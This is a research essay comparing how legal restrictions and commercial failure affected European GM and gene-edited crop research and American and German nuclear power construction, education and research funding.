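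The rules also affected laboratory research. Lheureux and Menrad cite a study of scientific publications that found a decline in European output in plant biotechnology, which they blame on legal uncertainty about selling the crops. When the survey asked about research projects in general, not just field trials, companies reported cancelling many of them. According to the Commission, small and medium-sized firms had stopped taking part in innovative plant biotechnology. Lheureux and Menrad feared that these firms would not return even once the law became clearer.

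Some countries still do laboratory research on GM or gene-edited plants without running field trials. Ricroch and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, looked for information on 141 countries and found 11 that did this. They also cite evidence that Europe is among the leaders in plant gene-editing research but lags in turning it into crops. Laboratory research probably fell less than field trials, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

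### Where companies and trials went

By 2003 the Commission was reporting that large biotechnology companies had moved research, trials and sales of new GM crops out of the EU. In the best-known departure, the German chemical company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops solely for European farmers. It said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. The moratorium had ended eight years earlier, so BASF was leaving because it no longer expected the European market to open.

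Ricroch and colleagues likewise say that large German firms moved their research centres away because the EU market rejected GM products. They add that French researchers and companies had to move trials to Britain or Argentina. The French seed company Florimond Desprez helped develop HB4, a drought-resistant GM wheat, through a joint venture with the Argentine firm Bioceres. Several countries have approved it for cultivation, but nobody sells it in Europe.

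These examples do not prove that most European research moved abroad. Ricroch and colleagues also examined 33 scientific papers on field trials of gene-edited plants and found that most collaborations were within a single country. They saw no general trend of European laboratories taking trials abroad, and suggest that most had either not run trials or not yet published them. The sample is small and would miss much of what companies do, since they often don't publish their results. Their finding is still compatible with the examples, because a multinational can move a trial to its own fields in another country, while a university group may lack the land, partner or money for a trial abroad.

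A foreign trial is also an imperfect replacement for a local one, because it shows how a plant copes with another country's soil, weather and pests. The results may be of limited use to a breeder developing a variety for northern France.

### Trials that ended without a ban

In 2015 the EU let each member state ban the cultivation of a GM crop on its territory even after the EU had approved it. France, Germany and Italy opted out. The change might have broken the deadlock over approvals, because a government no longer had to block a crop across the EU to keep it out of its own fields. But it also meant that a company could spend years obtaining EU approval and then find the largest markets closed.

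The opt-outs apply to farming, and trials remain legal. Ricroch and colleagues nevertheless report that the opt-outs directly affected trials in some countries, and that the number of member states with trials has fallen since 2015.

France's last trial of a genetically modified crop took place in 2013, and nobody has applied for permission to run one since. No French law prohibits trials, but Ricroch and colleagues call the situation a de facto ban. In one respect it goes further than the moratorium of 1998–2004, because companies still applied for approval then, although governments withheld it.

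German trials continued until 2017. Ricroch and colleagues attribute their end to a new government's strong opposition to GM crops and say regulation played no part. This explanation is incomplete. A government that leaves the law unchanged can still refuse permission, cut research funds or make researchers feel that applying is pointless, and these would affect companies and universities differently.

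It is clearer why research declined in Italy, where supporting it became politically unpopular and public and private funders gradually cut their spending to nothing. Unlike France and Germany, Italy has started to reverse course. In June 2023 its political parties voted unanimously to allow trials of plants made with newer techniques, and by 2025 it was one of the countries with approved rice trials.

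### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

It was not clear whether EU rules on genetically modified crops applied to newer techniques such as CRISPR gene editing. Plant breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then selected the useful mutations. The EU's 2001 directive counts the resulting plants as genetically modified but exempts them from its rules. CRISPR also causes mutations, though at a chosen place in the plant's DNA, and it need not leave foreign DNA behind. Many scientists therefore expected the exemption to cover it.

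In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that gene-edited plants needed the same permissions as transgenic ones, because the exemption for mutation methods covered only those with a history of conventional use and "a long safety record". The case began as a dispute about older methods. In 2014 nine French farming and environmental associations asked the prime minister to halt the sale and cultivation of oilseed rape and sunflowers that tolerate weedkiller. He did not reply, so they went to France's highest administrative court, which referred the legal questions to the EU court.

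The Court reasoned that exempting every method of causing mutations would defeat the directive's purpose of guarding against new risks. Many biologists replied that an edited plant may have a single small change, while radiation can alter much larger parts of the genome, so the rules were stricter for the more precise method.

Wesseler and Purnhagen expected the ruling to reduce investment and push research towards the Americas or China. They cited estimates that a company will invest only if each additional euro of approval costs is matched by €7–14 of additional benefits, because a company unsure of the result can wait. They also pointed out that the ruling could protect breeders who sell only in Europe from foreign competition.

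Trials of gene-edited plants have increased since the ruling. Ricroch and colleagues put the total for the EU and Britain since 2016 at about 50. Testbiotech, a German group that campaigns for strict regulation of genetic engineering, puts it at about 100 by March 2026 in *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026). The difference between the two totals is not an exact measure of growth, because Testbiotech combines official registers with its own data and includes some Swiss trials.

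The increase shows that the ruling did not end this research, but CRISPR was spreading quickly everywhere, so there might have been more trials without it. Comparison with other countries is difficult because lighter regulation can make a country's research look smaller than it is. Trials of deregulated crops often go unrecorded, and the United States does not publish complete data on gene-edited plants. In 2022–23 Ricroch and colleagues found 23 trials of gene-edited plants in six countries, three of which were in the EU (Belgium, Denmark and Sweden), but these gaps in the records mean that the count may overstate Europe's share.

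The ruling may also have influenced what researchers tested. All the recent gene-edited plants in EU trials had simple changes of the kind the Commission proposed to deregulate in 2023. Ricroch and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have avoided plants with more complex changes because they expected trouble getting them to market. But scientists may also prefer older methods for inserting long stretches of DNA.

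### England after the 2023 Act

Britain left the EU in 2020 and then relaxed its rules on gene editing. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 regulates "precision-bred" plants and animals, whose genetic changes could also have arisen through traditional breeding, separately from other GM organisms.

The Act applies only in England. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment and farming department, says businesses can sell precision-bred products in Scotland and Wales but farmers cannot grow the crops there. Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU rules, allows neither. The regulations that implement the Act date from 2025.

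Ricroch and colleagues rank Britain, Belgium and Sweden as the most innovative European countries for these trials in 2022–23. Britain had field trials of gene-edited barley, wheat and camelina (an oilseed). The Act cannot be the main reason for Britain's ranking. Cambridge's Crop Science Centre, for example, announced its barley trial in April 2022, almost a year before the Act became law, though the government had already reduced the paperwork for trials. Belgium and Sweden also ranked highly under the stricter EU rules, perhaps because their national authorities had been more welcoming.

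It will be hard to tell whether the Act has increased research. Testbiotech, which wants more oversight, complains that trials of gene-edited plants in the UK no longer need formal approval and that the public can learn very little about them. The change also makes it harder to compare the number of trials before and after the Act.

### What the 2026 regulation changes

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted lighter rules for some gene-edited plants. The rules cover plants made by targeted mutation or by adding DNA from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. The regulation calls these methods "new genomic techniques" and sorts the plants into two categories.

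Category 1 plants have changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and the number and size of those changes must stay within set limits. Almost all GM rules will stop applying to these plants, but seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Defra describes this treatment as similar to England's. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and stay under the GM rules. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* lists some concessions for them, including a risk assessment tailored to the plant and a possible exemption from environmental monitoring after a product goes on sale.

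The main change for research is in how a field trial begins. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) requires a scientist to ask a national authority to confirm that the plant belongs in category 1. The authority has 30 working days to report, and other countries and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority must decide within another 10 working days, so the process should take about eleven weeks. Once the plant is confirmed, the scientist can run trials of it anywhere in the EU without GM permits. If there is an objection, the Commission takes over and has up to 45 working days after the objection deadline to prepare the decision. A category 2 plant will still need consent for each trial.

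Scientists cannot use the new procedure until 17 July 2028, when the regulation that entered into force on 16 July 2026 begins to apply. The European Commission confirms that gene-edited plants remain under the existing GM rules until then. The Commission plans to adopt the detailed rules, including what evidence a scientist must provide, in early 2028. A laboratory choosing a project now therefore knows roughly where the boundary between the categories will be, but not exactly how to prove that a plant falls in the right category.

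Many other restrictions remain. The regulation does not cover animals, fungi or microorganisms. Governments can still ban growing category 2 plants, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Transgenic plants stay under the old rules, because legislators thought genes from unrelated species might carry particular risks and saw no reason to change the requirements.

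Legislators also excluded two kinds of trait from category 1, however small the genetic change. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers cannot qualify, because growing them badly can produce resistant weeds or increase chemical use. Plants designed to produce a known insecticide cannot qualify either, because the insecticide might harm bees and other useful insects. Tolerance to weedkillers and resistance to insects made up 53% of the traits in European field trials from 1991 to 2001, so the 2026 regulation does little to revive the research that declined during the moratorium.

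## Did cost or regulation stop nuclear power construction?

Nuclear reactors, like genetically modified crops in Europe, remained legal after much of their market had disappeared. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s mainly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules also made reactors slower and more expensive to build, which helps explain why orders did not return for decades. The American case is therefore mostly a commercial failure, but regulation contributed, and nobody has measured how much for a whole power plant.

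### Orders and cancellations

A utility ordered its reactor from a manufacturer such as Westinghouse or General Electric, and needed a federal permit to build the plant and a licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The table adds up yearly counts from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy.

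| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–71 | 109 (18 a year) | 0 |
| 1972–74 | 108 (36 a year) | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 (3 a year) | 37 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–95 | 0 | 23 |

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to 4 in 1975. Utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and then none for the rest of the century. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* The boom of the early 1970s makes 1973 an unfair baseline, but orders in 1975–78 were also far below the pre-boom average.

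Orders for new reactors had already collapsed when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and utilities had made 53 of their 124 cancellations before that year. Hultman and Koomey (2013) use this timing to argue that the industry was in serious trouble before the accident, which many people blame for ending nuclear construction.

The accident came too late to be the original cause, but regulation could have been, because the rules had been tightening for years. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), the policy researcher Roger Pielke cites a count showing that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also forced the AEC to revise its rules, and the revision affected 88 reactors already in planning or under construction.

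### How delay raises the cost

Most studies compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what construction would cost if the plant were finished overnight and no interest built up. A utility actually borrows for years before the plant produces any electricity to sell.

Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $4 billion. The utility borrows an equal part of this at the end of each year of construction and repays nothing until the plant opens. If *C* is the overnight cost, *n* the number of years and *r* the yearly interest rate, the utility will owe

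$$\text{total cost} = \frac{C}{n} \times \frac{(1+r)^n - 1}{r}$$

| Construction time | Total at 5% interest | Total at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4.42 billion | $4.88 billion |
| 10 years | $5.03 billion | $6.37 billion |

Doubling both the construction time and the interest rate raises the interest from $0.42 billion to $2.37 billion, while the overnight cost stays at $4 billion. A real delay usually raises the overnight cost as well, because the utility has to keep paying engineers and supervisors.

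Regulators can delay a plant by demanding changes, but a utility can also slow construction because it no longer needs the electricity. The delay adds the same interest either way, so no one can tell from a plant's total cost who caused it.

### What the cost studies found

In 2007 Koomey and Nathan Hultman published a reactor-by-reactor study of the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants since 1970. They concluded that construction costs were rising rapidly before the Three Mile Island accident. They later found that the fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build, but the shortest construction time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974. Those reactors were partly built when the accident happened, so new safety rules may have forced changes to finished work. Koomey calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

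France is a useful check on explanations for rising nuclear costs in the United States. One state-owned utility built the French reactors in three standard series, and France had no accident like Three Mile Island, but Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study found that costs still rose. Grubler called this "negative learning by doing" and attributed it to the technology itself, because each generation of reactors was larger and more complex than the last. Pielke notes that costs rose only modestly within a series and that the larger increases came when the utility moved to a new design.

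In a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors ever built. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which summarises the paper in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

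Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also objected to the French data. By their account, the programme cost €83 billion without interest and €106 billion with it, while Lovering's group had used €73 billion.

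Their main complaint was that overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of what a utility pays. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that financing costs vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself.

A utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total cost, but overnight cost is a better guide to whether builders were using more labour and materials. However, overnight cost understates the harm done by regulation because it leaves out the interest that builds up during regulatory delays. Koomey and his co-authors make this point themselves, although they warn against blaming the accident too much.

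Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate the causes. They first checked whether American builders became more efficient as they repeated a design. For three of four standard designs, the first plant built was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. These costs include both the work of engineers redesigning a pipe to meet a new rule and that of supervisors on a badly organised site, so the 72% does not measure how much of the increase regulation caused.

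Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the effect of regulation more directly by studying the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and similar checks that interfered with the work. Most of the rest came from design changes and falling productivity that the rules did not directly cause. Safety concerns probably influenced some of those changes, so the full effect of regulation could be larger than 30%. But the costs they modelled were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and the 30% figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

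In interviews from the period, skilled workers on nuclear sites said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for materials or tools or because another crew was in the way. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in the construction industry as a whole. It dropped most steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that new rules were partly responsible, although it is harder to attribute the missing tools to the NRC.

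### The case for blaming regulation

Jeffrey Heninger puts most of the blame on regulation in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for lessons about artificial intelligence. He describes the United States as having "almost a de facto moratorium" on new nuclear power. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Heninger thinks changing the rules during construction was especially damaging, but is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this result or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no incentive to keep costs down.

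The best evidence for this view comes from reactors under construction at the time of the accident. Using Lovering's data, Pielke reports that their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. High interest rates cannot explain the difference in overnight cost, because overnight cost excludes interest.

But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new rules. Many of the reactors still unfinished in 1979 were already late or over budget, while quick and well-run projects were more likely to have opened by then. Costs had also been rising steeply before the accident. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reports from the same data that costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors completed before it.

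Some utilities also coped much better than others under the same regulator. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was under construction when the accident happened, but its builders finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity. The most expensive reactors of the period cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt (both in 2010 dollars).

The ninefold increase may also be exaggerated by a low starting point. General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million in 1963. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* explains that the company was willing to lose a great deal of money on such sales to win a place in the market. If the early prices were too low, part of the later increase only brought them up to the actual cost of building reactors.

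Heninger also estimates that the country could save $16 billion a year by switching a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power under better regulation. He assumes that better regulation would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, so the estimate cannot be evidence that regulation caused nuclear power's high costs. Replacing natural gas would save very little, according to his figures.

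AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that limiting construction also slowed learning, because builders had fewer chances to find cheaper methods. This could explain how a temporary obstacle had a lasting effect. The explanation fits the decades after 1980 better than the 1970s, when American builders had plenty of practice but their costs still rose.

### The case for blaming the market

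Utilities ordered record numbers of reactors in 1972 and 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and while regulations were increasing. They stopped after the oil embargo of October 1973 and the recession that followed.

Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks, growth slowed to about 3% a year, at which rate doubling takes 23 years. A utility that had ordered plants for the faster rate would have far too many. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By Koomey's figures, this reserve rose to 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

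Interest rates also rose in the 1970s, but they did not peak at around 20% until about 1980. By then nobody was ordering reactors, so the peak can help explain only later cancellations.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a reason for about half of the cancellations. They cited trouble raising money as the only reason for 5 and a contributing reason for 39 others. They cited regulation as a contributing reason for 37, but never as the only one. In 18 cases another source of electricity had become cheaper, and in 6 a state refused permission.

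Utilities never cited regulation as the only reason, even though they had an interest in blaming regulators instead of their own forecasts. But the agency warned that the stated reasons might not be the real ones. It also explained that regulation could cause the other problems utilities cited. For example, if a new rule makes a plant more expensive and the utility struggles to borrow the extra money, the utility then reports a financial problem.

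Two other facts support the commercial explanation. Utilities also cancelled 39 fossil-fuel plants, which were not subject to nuclear safety rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, had no trouble raising money but could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors, because its customers would not need the electricity for many years.

State regulators usually let a utility recover what it had spent on a cancelled plant from its customers over about ten years, without a return on the money, and the utility could deduct the loss from its taxes. Under that arrangement, investors bore only about a third of the cost.

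Slower growth in electricity demand explains the collapse in reactor orders better than it explains the decades without new ones, since demand kept rising and utilities eventually needed more power plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) reported that no electric utility would seriously consider a new reactor. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, blames a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities had been able to pass much of the cost of a failed project on to their customers, but in a competitive market investors had to bear the risk. On this view the law did discourage nuclear construction, but it was an economic reform unrelated to safety.

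### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

American utilities tried again in the 2000s with the AP1000, a new Westinghouse reactor. Two projects went ahead, each adding two reactors to an existing plant, one at Vogtle in Georgia and the other at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The NRC licensed both under a newer procedure that covers construction and operation in a single license, partly to avoid the late surprises of the 1970s.

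Both projects ran far over budget. The losses drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in March 2017, and that July the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's owners finished both reactors at a total cost of about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

Pielke cites a government review that blamed Vogtle's overruns on incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and parts that repeatedly failed tests. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at the two sites installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. These are mostly failures of planning and management, although regulation may have contributed to some. Parts that fail a test need rework only because someone has set a standard, and workers lacked experience because of the long gap in construction.

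Safety concerns also affected reactor design before construction began. The magazine Regulation (2025) explains that designers of this generation of reactors added protection against core meltdowns and, after the attacks of September 2001, against aircraft crashes. These additions made the plants larger and more complex. Again, it is hard to separate the cost of the rules from the cost of making a dangerous technology safe enough for people to accept.

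Demand was weak as well. American electricity use grew only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2020, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. Even a well-run project would have been unlikely to prompt many others.

If utilities start building reactors again, it will be difficult to say how much looser rules contributed, because financing and demand are changing too. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the NRC. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises such efforts for tolerating greater risks from radiation. The federal government has also provided $17.5 billion in financing, according to *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), a report by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, and data centres are increasing demand.

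### Cheaper reactors in South Korea and China

South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, had an overnight cost of about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Reactors begun in 1997 cost $1,690, and the newest in Lovering's data cost between $1,762 and $2,061. Vogtle cost about $7,730 on the same basis, roughly four times as much as the newest South Korean reactors.

China's costs fell even further. Pielke cites a 2025 study of the country's 58 operating reactors, in which the overnight cost dropped from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 with imported French technology to about $1,300 for recent Chinese designs. In the study, the best predictor of a plant's cost was how many of its parts came from Chinese factories, which charged about half as much as foreign suppliers.

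Falling costs in South Korea and China are good evidence that reactors do not have to become more expensive, but weaker evidence that regulation made American reactors expensive. Both countries have nuclear regulators, and their state-owned companies built similar reactors one after another, while American utilities bought many different designs from four manufacturers. Adopting only the two countries' regulations would therefore not bring American costs down to theirs.

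South Korea's low costs may also have come with some loss of quality control. A 2012 scandal over falsified certificates for parts delayed several reactors there.

### A legal halt or a commercial failure?

Officials in the United States mostly kept granting approvals, so "de facto moratorium" is a poor description of what happened there. The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months after Three Mile Island, then licensed 49 reactors to run at full power between 1980 and 1990. It issued no construction permits after 1979, but by then utilities were no longer ordering reactors.

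The fall in orders between 1973 and 1978 was a commercial failure, though rising regulatory costs probably made it worse. The long absence of new orders is harder to classify. Utilities ordered no reactors at first because they had excess capacity, and later because they had cheaper alternatives, but reactors might have competed better if safety rules had been more stable. The available studies don't show whether utilities would then have ordered a few more reactors or many more.

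American nuclear construction is therefore not clear evidence that commercial failures last a long time, and it is even weaker evidence about bans. Some places did restrict reactors by law. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear sites until the waste problem was solved, and Germany later closed all its nuclear plants by political decision. Both count as legal restrictions in this comparison, whatever the market was doing at the time.

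## What happened to nuclear research after construction stopped?

American nuclear engineering kept shrinking for more than twenty years after utilities stopped ordering reactors. Student numbers were lowest around 2000 and had largely recovered by 2012, but by then more than half the university departments and research reactors were gone. Germany ended nuclear power by law. Its government kept paying for nuclear research, mostly on safety and waste, while its universities gave up many professorships. The two countries offer the closest available comparison between commercial failure and legal restriction in the same field, although the German decline began before the law.

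### Students, departments and university reactors

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) and its predecessors have surveyed American nuclear engineering programmes since 1972. The figures in the table come from ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017), except the 2022 figure, which comes from ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*. Enrolment covers graduate students and undergraduates in their last two years.

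| Measure | Peak | Lowest point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees a year | Almost 865 (1978) | 120 (2001) | Over 600 (2012), 454 (2022) |
| Master's degrees a year | Over 550 (1977) | 130 (2002) | Over 300 (2012–15) |
| Students enrolled | Almost 3,900 (1975) | About 1,215 (2000) | Over 3,450 (2015) |

Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering fell by 86% from their peak in the late 1970s, but that peak came at the end of a boom. American universities awarded about 560 nuclear engineering degrees at all levels in 1966 and a little over 300 at the low point, a fall of a bit over 40%. We also have no comparison with another field, and some of the missing students may have preferred computing.

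Graduate enrolment peaked in 1975, the year reactor orders collapsed. The number of bachelor's degrees peaked three years later, because students who had already chosen the subject finished it. Fewer than 500 students graduated in 1988, according to a 1990 report from the National Academies. The steepest decline came later. By the 1990s, the last plants under construction were opening, and the Department of Energy was giving universities little more than fuel for their reactors.

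Governments were also slow to adjust their research budgets. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), mostly rich countries, were spending almost $8 billion a year on nuclear research in the mid-1970s. According to EnergyNow (2023), that figure rose by more than half by the early 1980s, when American utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors. Nuclear's share of these countries' public energy research has since fallen from 60% to 20%, Enlit reports, though it has stopped falling. Spending may have fallen less steeply than the share, because governments also began to spend more on other kinds of energy.

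The closed programmes did not reopen when students returned. ORISE counted 77 programmes in 1975, 38 in 2000 and 35 in 2015. *The Future of University Nuclear Engineering Programs*, which Corradini, Adams and colleagues wrote for the Department of Energy in 2000, describes a spiral in which low enrolment led universities to close programmes, which reduced enrolment further. Over two-thirds of the remaining professors were 45 or older.

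University reactors disappeared even faster. The United States had 63 of these small reactors for teaching and experiments in the early 1980s and 25 by 2008, according to the American Physical Society's *Readiness of the U.S. Nuclear Workforce for 21st Century Challenges* (2008). The main problem was money rather than safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Research Reactors Dwindling in U.S. as Funding, Interest Drop* (1998). Around 2001, Cornell was closing its reactor even though an advisory panel had recommended $250,000 in federal support for it (Nuclear Engineering International's *Research reactor to close*). In Physics Today in 2002, a government reactor expert worried that each university was making a sensible local decision while nobody looked after the national total.

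### Why students returned before reactor orders did

Enrolment began to rise around 2000, several years before American utilities seriously planned new reactors. By APS's count, undergraduate enrolment quadrupled from 480 in 1999 to 1,933 in 2007. One explanation is federal money. In 1997 a presidential advisory committee urged the government to invest in nuclear education again, and the Department of Energy increased its support over the following decade.

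APS concludes that enrolment closely followed federal funding. It relied partly on answers from university departments, which received the money and had an incentive to call it important. Universities were also recruiting harder, and public concern about climate change had made nuclear power more attractive. The Department of Energy then declared its mission complete and asked for almost no university funding for 2007 and 2008. Congress continued a reduced programme, moving most of it to the NRC, the nuclear regulator. Undergraduate enrolment kept rising until about 2012, so students evidently had other reasons for choosing the subject.

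Jobs were probably one reason nuclear engineering studies recovered. Although construction had stopped, about 100 American power reactors were still running and needed engineers, and many of their owners planned to keep them open longer than originally intended. The engineers who had joined in the 1960s and 1970s were retiring. IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback* reported that there were three jobs for each new graduate.

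The recovery did not last, as the table shows. By 2017 ORISE thought the expected nuclear revival was winding down because natural gas was cheap and electricity demand was growing slowly. Bachelor's degrees fell by a quarter between 2012 and 2022, and two more universities, Cincinnati and Maine, had closed their programmes or were closing them.

### What kept nuclear expertise alive

APS found that besides hiring graduates of nuclear engineering departments, power companies retrained other engineers, usually mechanical ones, and hired people retiring from the navy, which runs reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. The navy became a smaller source after the Cold War, and the US Naval Academy graduated its last nuclear engineers in 1999.

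The weapons laboratories also trained their own staff, partly because no university could teach weapons design openly. Over forty years the number of Americans earning doctorates in nuclear chemistry fell to a few a year, yet APS saw no sign that the weapons programme had been harmed. It suspected that cuts had hidden the problem because the laboratories then needed fewer people.

As reactor orders dwindled, university researchers received a smaller share of their funding for work on commercial power reactors and took up other uses of radiation and nuclear reactions. Corradini and colleagues list accelerators, materials and fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Graduates also found work in medical imaging and cancer treatment. The number of new graduates planning to work in industry fell from 366 in 1975 to 189 in 2015.

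Counts of students and departments understate how much research on power reactors shrank, because a department could survive by doing less of it, just as a stem cell laboratory could survive by switching to adult cells.

### Germany's phase-out

The German government agreed with the power companies in June 2000 to phase out nuclear power and put the agreement into law in April 2002. A later government extended the reactors' lives, then reversed itself after the 2011 Fukushima accident and set a final deadline of 2022. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

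In 1995, 22 German universities and 13 colleges of applied science taught nuclear engineering. By 2002, only 11 universities and 6 colleges did. These figures come from ILK (2004), an expert commission that three southern German states had set up to advise them on nuclear safety. When a professor of nuclear engineering retired, the university often gave the post to another subject or downgraded it, so the timing of the decline depended on retirements as well as on parliament's vote.

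Most of the period from 1995 to 2002 also came before the agreement. ILK traced the decline to the end of reactor construction, after which manufacturers cut staff and the industry needed almost no new graduates. Reunification in 1990 then added trained East Germans to the labor supply. ILK still believed the phase-out had greatly accelerated the decline, and it blamed the federal government for refusing to fund research on new reactor designs. It also thought German employers would need 40–60 nuclear specialists a year even if the phase-out went ahead.

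Federal funding held up better than the professorships. Three budget lines in BMWE's *Bundesbericht Energieforschung 2025* (2025), the economics ministry's report on energy research, cover most work on nuclear safety, waste and radiation:

| Federal funding (million euros) | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National research centres | 35.8 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Research ministry projects, largely for young scientists | 13.1 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
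| Safety research on nuclear facilities | not listed | 38.3 | 38.3 | not listed |

The three lines add up to about €92 million in both 2020 and 2023, so closing the last power plants caused no sudden cut, although inflation reduced what the money could buy. The figures begin in 2015, four years after the 2011 decision, which is too late to show whether that decision led to cuts. Walter Tromm, who heads the nuclear safety programme at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the trade journal atw that basic funding for the research centres had fallen continuously over twenty years (*Interview mit Dr. Thomas Walter Tromm* (2024)). His account fits the budget figures if most of the decline came before 2015 or through inflation.

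In 2018 the German economics ministry's reactor safety projects employed 43 doctoral students, according to Bundesregierung's *Erhalt von Forschungs- und Entwicklungskapazitäten in der Kernforschung* (2019), the government's reply to questions from members of parliament. The ministry was funding projects at 16 universities and colleges. But the federal government could not create or save professorships, because Germany's states and universities decide on those. Projects usually last three or four years, which is long enough to train a doctoral student but does not provide a university career afterwards.

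Nuclear research at German universities has declined slowly since construction stopped, with new posts replacing some of those lost. In July 2026 the nuclear chemistry section of the German Chemical Society (GDCh) reported in *Stärkung der Universitäten in nuklearen Fächern* (2026) that Mannheim had abolished its post in radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive substances, and that Karlsruhe and Heidelberg would probably give theirs to another subject. The section also expected the research reactor at Mainz to close. But Berlin had refilled a professorship, and Leipzig, Cottbus and Karlsruhe had gained new ones, which the federal government in effect paid for.

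The phase-out law applied to commercial power plants and set no closing date for research reactors. Universities therefore lost professorships either because the law discouraged research it did not restrict or because there was no power industry to hire the graduates. The retirements and gradual closures fit both explanations.

The kind of research changed more clearly. By 2024, funding rules published in the Bundesanzeiger, Germany's official gazette, covered the safety of reactors in use or under development abroad, including small ones. German scientists could again get federal money to study new reactors, but only to assess other countries' designs.

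Some of the expertise also left the country. Nuklearforum Schweiz, a Swiss industry group, wrote in *Lehre, Forschung und Nachwuchs in der Schweizer Kernenergie* (2019) that Germany was a source of highly qualified workers for Swiss plants, and expected the supply to shrink quickly once the last German reactor closed. German engineering and inspection companies have taken on more foreign work but kept many of the jobs in Germany.

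### Italy and the limits of the comparison

Italy gave up nuclear power much earlier. Voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last plants had closed by 1990. A second referendum in 2011 blocked a plan to build new ones. Yet the German chemists hold Italy up as a model because it still does basic nuclear research and trains nuclear engineers to a high standard.

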